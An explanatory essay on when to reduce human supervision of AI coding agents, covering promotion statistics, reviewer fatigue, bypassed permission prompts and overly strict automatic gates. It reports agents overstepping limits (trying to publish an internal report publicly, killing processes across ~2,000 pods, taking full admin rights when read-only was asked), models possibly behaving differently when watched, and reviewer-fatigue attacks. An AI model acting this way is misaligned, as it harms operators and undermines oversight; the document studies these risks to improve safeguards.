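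Safety also has its own minimum score, because an average can hide a serious weakness. An agent with full marks for everything else and zero for safety would score 80, enough for T3. If safety falls below the minimum, or the system detects an injection attack, the agent moves down immediately. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

The main weakness is that an agent in T1 can only read, so the 50 actions in its window provide little evidence about whether it can write safely. Human approval in T2 reduces the danger, provided the system correctly identifies high-risk writes. Weber and Taneja's drafting stage avoids this problem because the agent practises the task it will later do alone. AWS also gives each agent one overall score instead of a score for each type of task. It offers the design as a starting template and reports no results.

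### What do 100 clean deployments show?

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) gives exact numerical requirements for agents that help test and release software. For an agent that only just meets each requirement, the last column of this table gives the worst true rate that the evidence can't rule out with 95% confidence.

| New level of autonomy | Requirement | Worst rate not ruled out |
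|---|---|---|
| Acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 72% accuracy |
| Acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions | 80% agreement |
| Acting alone with a kill switch and continuous audits | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | 90% success, 3% violations |

The violation figure comes from the same calculation as the earlier limit for a clean log. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 2.95%. That rate would mean about 35 violations a year at the 3.2 deployments a day in Baqar and colleagues' case study.

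An agent that violates policy in 1% of its deployments has a 37% chance of getting through 100 without a violation. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 90%. The requirement therefore excludes very bad agents but does little to separate a mediocre one from a good one. At the same pace, collecting the 2,995 clean trials needed to put a 0.1% upper limit on the violation rate would take more than two and a half years.

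Baqar and colleagues didn't test these requirements in their case study, because they moved the agent up on a schedule. It spent two weeks making recommendations, two weeks acting with approval and four weeks acting alone within narrow limits, and never reached the highest level. They describe the results as anonymised or simulated, and their figures for how often people overrode the agent differ, with 12.6% in the table and 14.3% in the text. If agreement means the share of cases people didn't override, it was 87.4% or 85.7%, below the 90% required for the level at which the agent spent its last four weeks.

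The table also lists one blocked policy violation, but the text mentions none. The company should count blocked attempts when it considers a promotion, because promotion may remove the check that stopped them.

A fixed number of days is weak evidence because the amount of work varies. In two weeks, one agent may make 400 pushes and another ten. Counting sessions is only slightly better, since one session may be a question about the code and the next a database migration. Either way, the agent could finish its warm-up without facing a risky decision.

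A completed task isn't necessarily a clean trial. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 sessions of one developer working with coding agents. They estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without any independent check after the agent's last edit. If the same share of 100 "clean" deployments had no check, only 77 would count, and the upper limit on the violation rate would rise from 3% to 3.8%. Their software detected whether a check had run but not whether the code had passed it, so the share of properly verified episodes could be even lower.

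### Repeated checks

Suppose the company checks after every deployment whether the last 100 were free of violations. Even a bad agent will eventually pass this test by luck, because it can try again after each violation. An agent with a 3% violation rate has only a 5% chance of passing at the first opportunity, but on average it would pass after about 670 deployments, with about 20 violations along the way.

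A sequential test, such as the e-process from the hospital example, prevents this. To test whether the violation rate is 1% or more, the engineers would start with a value of 1, multiply it by 1.005 after each clean deployment and by 0.505 after each violation, and promote the agent when the value reaches 20.

An agent without any violations would need 601 deployments to qualify, compared with 299 if the engineers checked only once. Each violation would add about 137 deployments. The higher requirement limits the chance of ever qualifying to at most 5% for an agent whose true violation rate stays at 1% or more.

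The engineers must also account for the number of task types. If they ran this test on 20 types and the agent was unsafe at all of them, they could expect one to pass by luck. Raising the required evidence from 20 to 400 would keep the chance of at least one wrong promotion at 5% or less, but a clean run would then take 1,202 deployments per type to pass.

### Coverage of task types

The 100 clean deployments might include 90 text and styling changes, eight application code changes and two database migrations. The limit on the violation rate would be 3.3% for the text and styling changes, 31% for the code changes and 78% for the migrations. The overall limit of 3% holds only if the agent's future work has the same mix. Promotion could change that mix, because developers may give the agent more migrations once it no longer has to wait for approval.

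Higher levels of autonomy should also require stronger evidence. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the design requires more simulated scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. Simulations are particularly useful for rare tasks, since a company that does two migrations a month would need more than twelve years to observe 299 of them.

### A sample rule for the coding agent

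At the end of its first day, the company's agent still needed approval for pushes beyond its own working branch. Suppose the company now wants to let it push to shared branches in internal repositories with only the automatic gate checking those pushes. If a bad push costs $200 to repair and a review costs $2, review is worthwhile when the chance of a bad push exceeds 1%. These numbers are invented starting points.

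| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Minimum evidence | Reviewers check every push until the sequential test for a 1% violation rate reaches 20 |
| Coverage | At least 60 reviewed pushes each for application code, tests, configuration, dependencies and build scripts |
| Synthetic tests | The gate misses no more than 5 of 100 dangerous pushes in any held-out family |
| Reviewer check | Reviewers refuse at least 36 of 40 bad pushes planted in their queue |
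| Audits after promotion | Reviewers check a random 20% of pushes |
| Immediate demotion | The agent leaks data or tries to avoid the gate or the logs, or any developer asks for demotion |
| Demotion for a poor record | Auditors find two violations in the latest 200 audited pushes |

A push counts as a violation if it shouldn't run, even if the gate flagged it. The test then puts an upper bound on how often the agent proposes a bad push, and this bound holds even if the gate catches nothing. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2% would need about 830 pushes to qualify, or four weeks at 30 pushes a day. The reviews would cost about $1,660.

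The coverage requirement is a compromise. Sixty clean pushes of one kind are still consistent with a violation rate of nearly 5% for that kind. Lowering that upper bound to 1% for all five kinds would take about 1,500 clean pushes. If the agent rarely changes build scripts, the company can promote it for the other four kinds and keep reviewing its build script changes.

The synthetic tests check the gate on dangers that may not have come up during the warm-up. If the gate misses five of 100 tests, its true miss rate on similar cases could still be about 10%. The planted pushes show whether reviewers are paying attention, and the software must never run them. If reviewers catch 90% of bad pushes, a 1% limit on recorded violations allows an actual rate of about 1.1%.

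*HAIF* suggests 20% as a starting audit rate for teams without historical data. If the agent's violation rate rose to 2%, auditors working at that audit rate would find the second violation after an average of 500 pushes, ten of them bad. With a 5% audit rate, finding it would take an average of 2,000 pushes, 40 of them bad, at a cost of $8,000. The company could reduce the audit rate later, but it would then notice problems more slowly.

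Demoting the agent only after a second violation prevents one minor mistake from ending its autonomy. Over 200 audited pushes, an agent with a 2% violation rate has about a 91% chance of demotion, compared with about 6% for an agent with a 0.2% rate. After demotion, the agent would have to meet the whole rule again with new evidence.

### When should the warm-up start again?

If the company replaces the agent's model, its old test results are still valid, but they describe a different agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current system. The company can apply this distinction by recording the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and user group with every episode. When one of them changes, the engineers can look up which promotions depended on it.

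Shajari describes three responses. The company can withdraw selected permissions until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep a permission because the earlier evidence explicitly covered this kind of change. Withdrawing permissions is safest when nobody knows what the change will affect.

A new model should usually restart the warm-up for every task type, because any of the agent's habits may have changed. A new tool affects the tasks that use it and any others its output can influence. For example, a web search tool can't change any files, but prompt injection in its results can influence what the agent pushes.

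A new permission needs its own evidence and can make old mistakes more dangerous. A badly written clean-up command may have been harmless only because the agent had no access to the customer database. New users may phrase requests differently. If support staff start using an agent that has worked only with developers, its record won't cover their vaguer requests.

Sometimes the evidence stops applying even though the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a trading agent passes its tests in calm markets, and then the market becomes volatile. The system can lower the agent's trading limits or require approval until there is evidence that covers the new conditions. It also rejects orders authorised before the change but still queued. The company should likewise reject queued pushes when it demotes its agent. Shajari tested the approach only in a prototype with simulated trading.

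Whenever an agent's prompt, configuration or tools change, AWS tests the new version, including with simulated attacks. One unauthorised tool call in an attack test blocks the release. AWS doesn't describe sending a changed agent back to T1. Khan and K S propose replaying earlier tasks with the new version and demoting the agent if it does worse. Replays could shorten a second warm-up because the company already has the tasks, but they can't cover the new work that comes with a new tool or user group.

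### What users do in practice

Individual users usually loosen supervision without any such rule. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before it released auto mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experience provides some evidence, but often less than a user may think. If someone noticed no problems in 50 sessions, up to 6% of their sessions could still go wrong. After 750 clean sessions the limit would be 0.4%, if the work stayed the same and the user noticed every problem. But the user may have changed models, tools and projects in that time. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting.

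Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late if a harmful command has already finished.

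For agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. A promotion rule would normally require more evidence before reducing supervision of complex work. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls because approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and because experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

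## What goes wrong when the warm-up lasts too long?

Each extra week of warm-up takes up reviewers' time and can also make the supervision worse. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions get used to approving, and some switch the prompts off. The evidence already collected also gets older while the company waits for more.

### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

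The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using them as a second check after the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

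Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, sampling error puts the 13.6% between roughly 12% and 16%, so the main doubts are about the set-up. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Developers might look harder at a command that names their own database. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Each session had only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

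Anthropic was also testing its own product. A classifier probably handles clearly dangerous commands better than ambiguous ones, and the original classifier had missed 17% of the real overeager actions Anthropic tested it on. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

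The finding about people has some independent support. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### More prompts can mean less safety

Reviews are worth less when reviewers miss more dangerous actions. If a review costs $2 and the possible harm is $5,000, a reviewer who catches every dangerous action is worth using when the chance of harm is above 0.04%. That cutoff rises to 0.29% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, and to 0.8% if the reviewer catches 5%. A company that keeps reviewing everything may therefore be paying for reviews that its own cost rule no longer supports.

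A gate that prompts the developer more often may even catch fewer dangerous actions. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, and the developer stops 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5% in the rest. If dangerous actions are equally likely at any point in the session, the developer stops 11% of them on average. Now suppose the gate automatically allows the 50 safest-looking actions, and the other 50 contain 90% of the dangerous ones. The developer then stops 17% of that 90%, or about 15% of the total. Halving the prompts helps if the remaining half contains more than about 65% of the dangerous actions. This assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline, which Anthropic's study suggests but doesn't establish.

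*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same effect with 125 hand-labelled agent actions. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then the catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

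Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which he didn't fit to real people. The curve also looks optimistic, since his exhausted reviewer still catches 20%, more than Anthropic's testers caught when fresh. The simulation shows that too many escalations can do harm, but a company shouldn't copy the 64% figure.

An attacker could tire reviewers on purpose. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to start working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks of this kind, and that Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

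How quickly developers tire in their own work is less certain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers supervise coding agents, only hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

### How people escape strict settings

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users often reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the two rates aren't comparable measures of attention to danger. But they suggest that people still engage when a question is infrequent and clearly worth answering.

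Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

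Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. These percentages may refer to all active users or only to those with a rule, so either 48% or 24% of active users have effectively switched off the check on shell commands.

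OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe people switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, and approving commands they don't fully understand. A "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex in "YOLO" mode, which turns off approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give no percentages, so their account supports Anthropic's but doesn't show whether the problem is equally common.

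Suppose strict review catches 90% of the dangerous actions it checks, but developers bypass it in a quarter of their sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, it catches 67.5% of them overall. A milder review that catches 80% would do better if it didn't annoy developers enough to make them bypass it. Both catch rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a company should measure both how well review works when it's on and how often people bypass it.

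Turning off approval prompts can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Reports like these can't show how often damage occurs, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well.

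### What tired approvals do to the labels

The company also uses approvals as labels, so fatigue damages the data it needs for calibration. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 calls, of which 40 are dangerous, and approve 97% overall. If they notice 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they refuse about 5 and approve the other 35. The company then has 9,700 calls labelled acceptable, including 35 dangerous ones, and 300 labelled unacceptable, including 295 harmless ones.

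The mislabelled calls make the gate more lenient than the engineers intended. For a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 9,653rd lowest of the 9,700 scores, with 47 calls above it. If the 35 dangerous calls are all among those 47, only 12 calls above the threshold are acceptable. The actual false alarm rate is then about 0.12%, so the engineers could have lowered the threshold and caught more dangerous calls while staying within the 0.5% limit.

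The refused calls aren't reliable examples of danger either. If the engineers calibrated the miss rate on all 300, they would mostly be setting the threshold for commands that somebody disliked for reasons other than danger. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people can approve out of fatigue and their scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

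Labels can also depend on the reviewer. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in each of three reviewer roles. It labeled 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as a cautious one. Real colleagues may differ less, but a long warm-up is likely to involve more of them. A change of reviewer can then look like a change in the agent.

The planted pushes in the sample promotion rule would expose the problem, but they could also prevent the warm-up from ever ending. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would refuse five or six of the 40 planted pushes, and the rule requires 36. The agent would stay under review because its reviewers were inattentive, and more weeks of the same reviews would probably make the reviewers even less attentive.

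### When caution produces its own evidence

An automatic gate can also become stricter without good reason. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) presents RiskGate, a software library that compares an agent's recent behaviour with a reference pattern and blocks actions when the difference gets too large. The paper describes a feedback loop in which sparse early data lead to strict thresholds, which cause more blocks. The software records these blocks as further anomalies, which then seem to justify the strict thresholds.

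Suppose the company's agent has run few database commands, so the gate treats them strictly. It blocks 30 of the next 100, and one of those 30 is dangerous. If the software counts every block as an anomaly, database commands appear to go wrong 30% of the time instead of 1%. The next update lowers the threshold, the gate blocks 50 in 100, and the apparent rate rises to 50% even though the agent hasn't changed.

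Blocked commands never run, so the log contains no evidence that the gate was wrong to block them (the selective-labels problem). Somebody has to read the blocked commands to find the mistakes. At $2 a review, checking the first 30 would cost $60 and reveal 29 false alarms.

The loop is hardest to detect when there is the least data. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, an agent handles 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. The block rate for that group rises steadily from 12% to 38%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. RiskGate's test for unequal treatment needs at least 30 applications from the group, which takes 250 applications in total. By their calculation, the difference becomes statistically significant only at about the 408th application, when the group's block rate has reached about 33%.

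RiskGate's automatic controller can lower a threshold, leave it alone or stop the agent, but it can never raise a threshold. If θₜ is the threshold after t updates, then

θₜ₊₁ ≤ θₜ, and so θₜ ≤ θ₀.

A gate that starts at 0.2 will therefore never rise above 0.2 under this controller, even if thousands of good labels later show that 0.5 would be safe.

Random error makes such a gate stricter over time. Suppose 0.5 is the right threshold, and the engineers re-estimate it every week with a standard error of 0.05. An ordinary gate would move up and down around 0.5. A gate that can only tighten keeps the lowest estimate so far. If the errors are normal and independent, that estimate would be about 0.42 on average after 10 weeks and 0.39 after 50.

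Marín and Chaudhary don't let the gate loosen itself because an attacker might be able to manipulate it into doing so. They argue that too much restriction does harm but is reversible, since a person can always reconsider a blocked action, while the harm from too little may be permanent. They acknowledge that the controller can't correct excessive strictness and that a person has to step in.

RiskGate also has a separate learning method that can slowly shift toward a looser threshold. But the method depends on information about which past blocks were wrong, which Marín and Chaudhary expect to take from hours to months to arrive. They call its scoring conservative, although it penalises a wrong block twice as heavily as a missed danger.

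Marín and Chaudhary report no quantitative evaluation, such as measured detection or false alarm rates, and their examples apply the equations to assumed numbers. The feedback loop is therefore plausible, but how often it occurs is unknown. The rule only lets the gate tighten, so no experiment is needed to show that the gate can't loosen itself.

A strict gate can still be useful if someone has a fixed date for reconsidering its thresholds. But people may never schedule that review, because a strict gate causes no visible incidents to prompt one.

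### Evidence about yesterday's model

A new model normally restarts the warm-up, and new models arrive often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

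Suppose the company can audit 20 episodes a day and wants to rule out a violation rate above 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 clean episodes, or 150 days. The table shows what the company would know along the way if it found no violations.

| Length of warm-up | Episodes | Limit if auditors notice every violation | Limit if they notice 13.6% | Median times at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 300 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 0.3 |
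| 49 days | 980 | 0.31% | 2.2% | 1 |
| 100 days | 2,000 | 0.15% | 1.1% | 2 |
| 150 days | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.73% | 3.1 |

During a 150-day warm-up, the lead would typically change about three times. After GPT-4, no model in Epoch AI's data led for 100 days, so a company that always switched to the leader would never complete the warm-up. To finish within seven weeks, it would have to audit about 61 episodes a day.

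Few companies switch that often. Many use a single developer's models, which change less often than the overall lead. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. The seven-week figure therefore shows how soon a company that waits 150 days may be tempted to use a different model, not how long its evidence lasts.

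Refusing to upgrade would keep the evidence relevant, but the company might be using a model that makes more mistakes than its replacement. The company could never tell whether it was from the old model's record alone.

The table also shows diminishing returns. The first 300 clean episodes bring the limit down to 1%, and the next 300 lower it to 0.5%. The last 300, from 2,700 to 3,000, lower it by only about 0.01 percentage points, although they take 15 days, as the first 300 did.

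### Why a quiet warm-up can mislead

Even if the model stays the same, supervised sessions can differ from the work that follows. Companies sensibly start with easy tasks, and the approval prompts also affect how the sessions run. Trębacz and colleagues report that waiting for approvals often makes long background sessions impossible. If a company wants its agent to work overnight, a warm-up in which the agent stops every few minutes for approval will contain no examples of overnight work, however long the warm-up lasts.

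Supervisors also prevent the most informative failures. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A developer watching the session might have fixed the drive after the first error. The log would then show an ordinary upload, and nobody would have learned that Claude would try to publish the report when the upload failed.

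Suppose 1% of episodes would go wrong without help, but supervisors prevent 80% of those failures early and the log records the episodes as successes. The recorded failure rate is then 0.2%, and the chance of 300 episodes in a row with no recorded failure is about 55%, compared with 5% if nobody had helped. The company can reduce this error by recording every correction and asking afterwards what the agent was about to do, though the answer will sometimes be a guess.

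A model may also behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing or watching it. Constant approval requests are a strong clue, and a planted test may look artificial. If the violation rate is 0.1% under supervision and 2% without it, a million supervised episodes would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, a model could hide its intentions by making requests that look harmless. This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement of how agents behave after a warm-up. Random audits that the agent can't detect would provide better evidence than more sessions with visible supervision.

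### The cost of ending too early

A company can end the warm-up by replacing human approval with an automatic gate, or by using neither. The first option may reduce safety only slightly for routine work, since Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed. The second is much riskier. In the prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded about three times as often without Auto-review as with it. Two incidents that auto mode stopped at Anthropic show how large the damage could be. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, Claude was asked for read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

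How long to wait depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. After 300 clean episodes, the violation rate could still be as high as 1%. At 20 episodes a day and $200 a mistake, mistakes would cost up to $40 a day, as much as the reviews do. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of them would save at most about $5 a day, so there would be little reason to continue. If each mistake cost $5,000, the loss could reach $1,000 a day, and even those inattentive reviewers would save up to $136 a day, more than the $40 the reviews cost. In that case, the company should keep reviewing and look for better reviewers.

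Waiting can also mean that less work gets done. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. At that rate, a team that ships 100 a month with manual approval would ship 125 fewer over a five-month delay. But the adopters chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

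The evidence on both sides is uneven. Researchers have measured human detection in an artificial setting, bypass rates among real users, and attack success with and without a gate. But the arguments that strict gates produce evidence that seems to justify keeping them strict, and that supervised agents look safer than they are, rely on reasoning and invented or assumed numbers. So does any estimate of how fast evidence loses its value, because Epoch AI measured changes in the leading model, not in how often agents cause harm. None of these studies compared companies that ended the warm-up early with those that ended it late.

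A deadline would limit several of these problems. The company could decide in advance that after six weeks it will promote the agent for a type of task, narrow the task until the evidence is sufficient, or stop using the agent for it. Extending the warm-up would then require a reason, such as a particular kind of push that hasn't come up often enough.

Some human review should be permanent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on. If those are the only prompts a developer gets, there may be three a day instead of three hundred, and the developer is more likely to read them.
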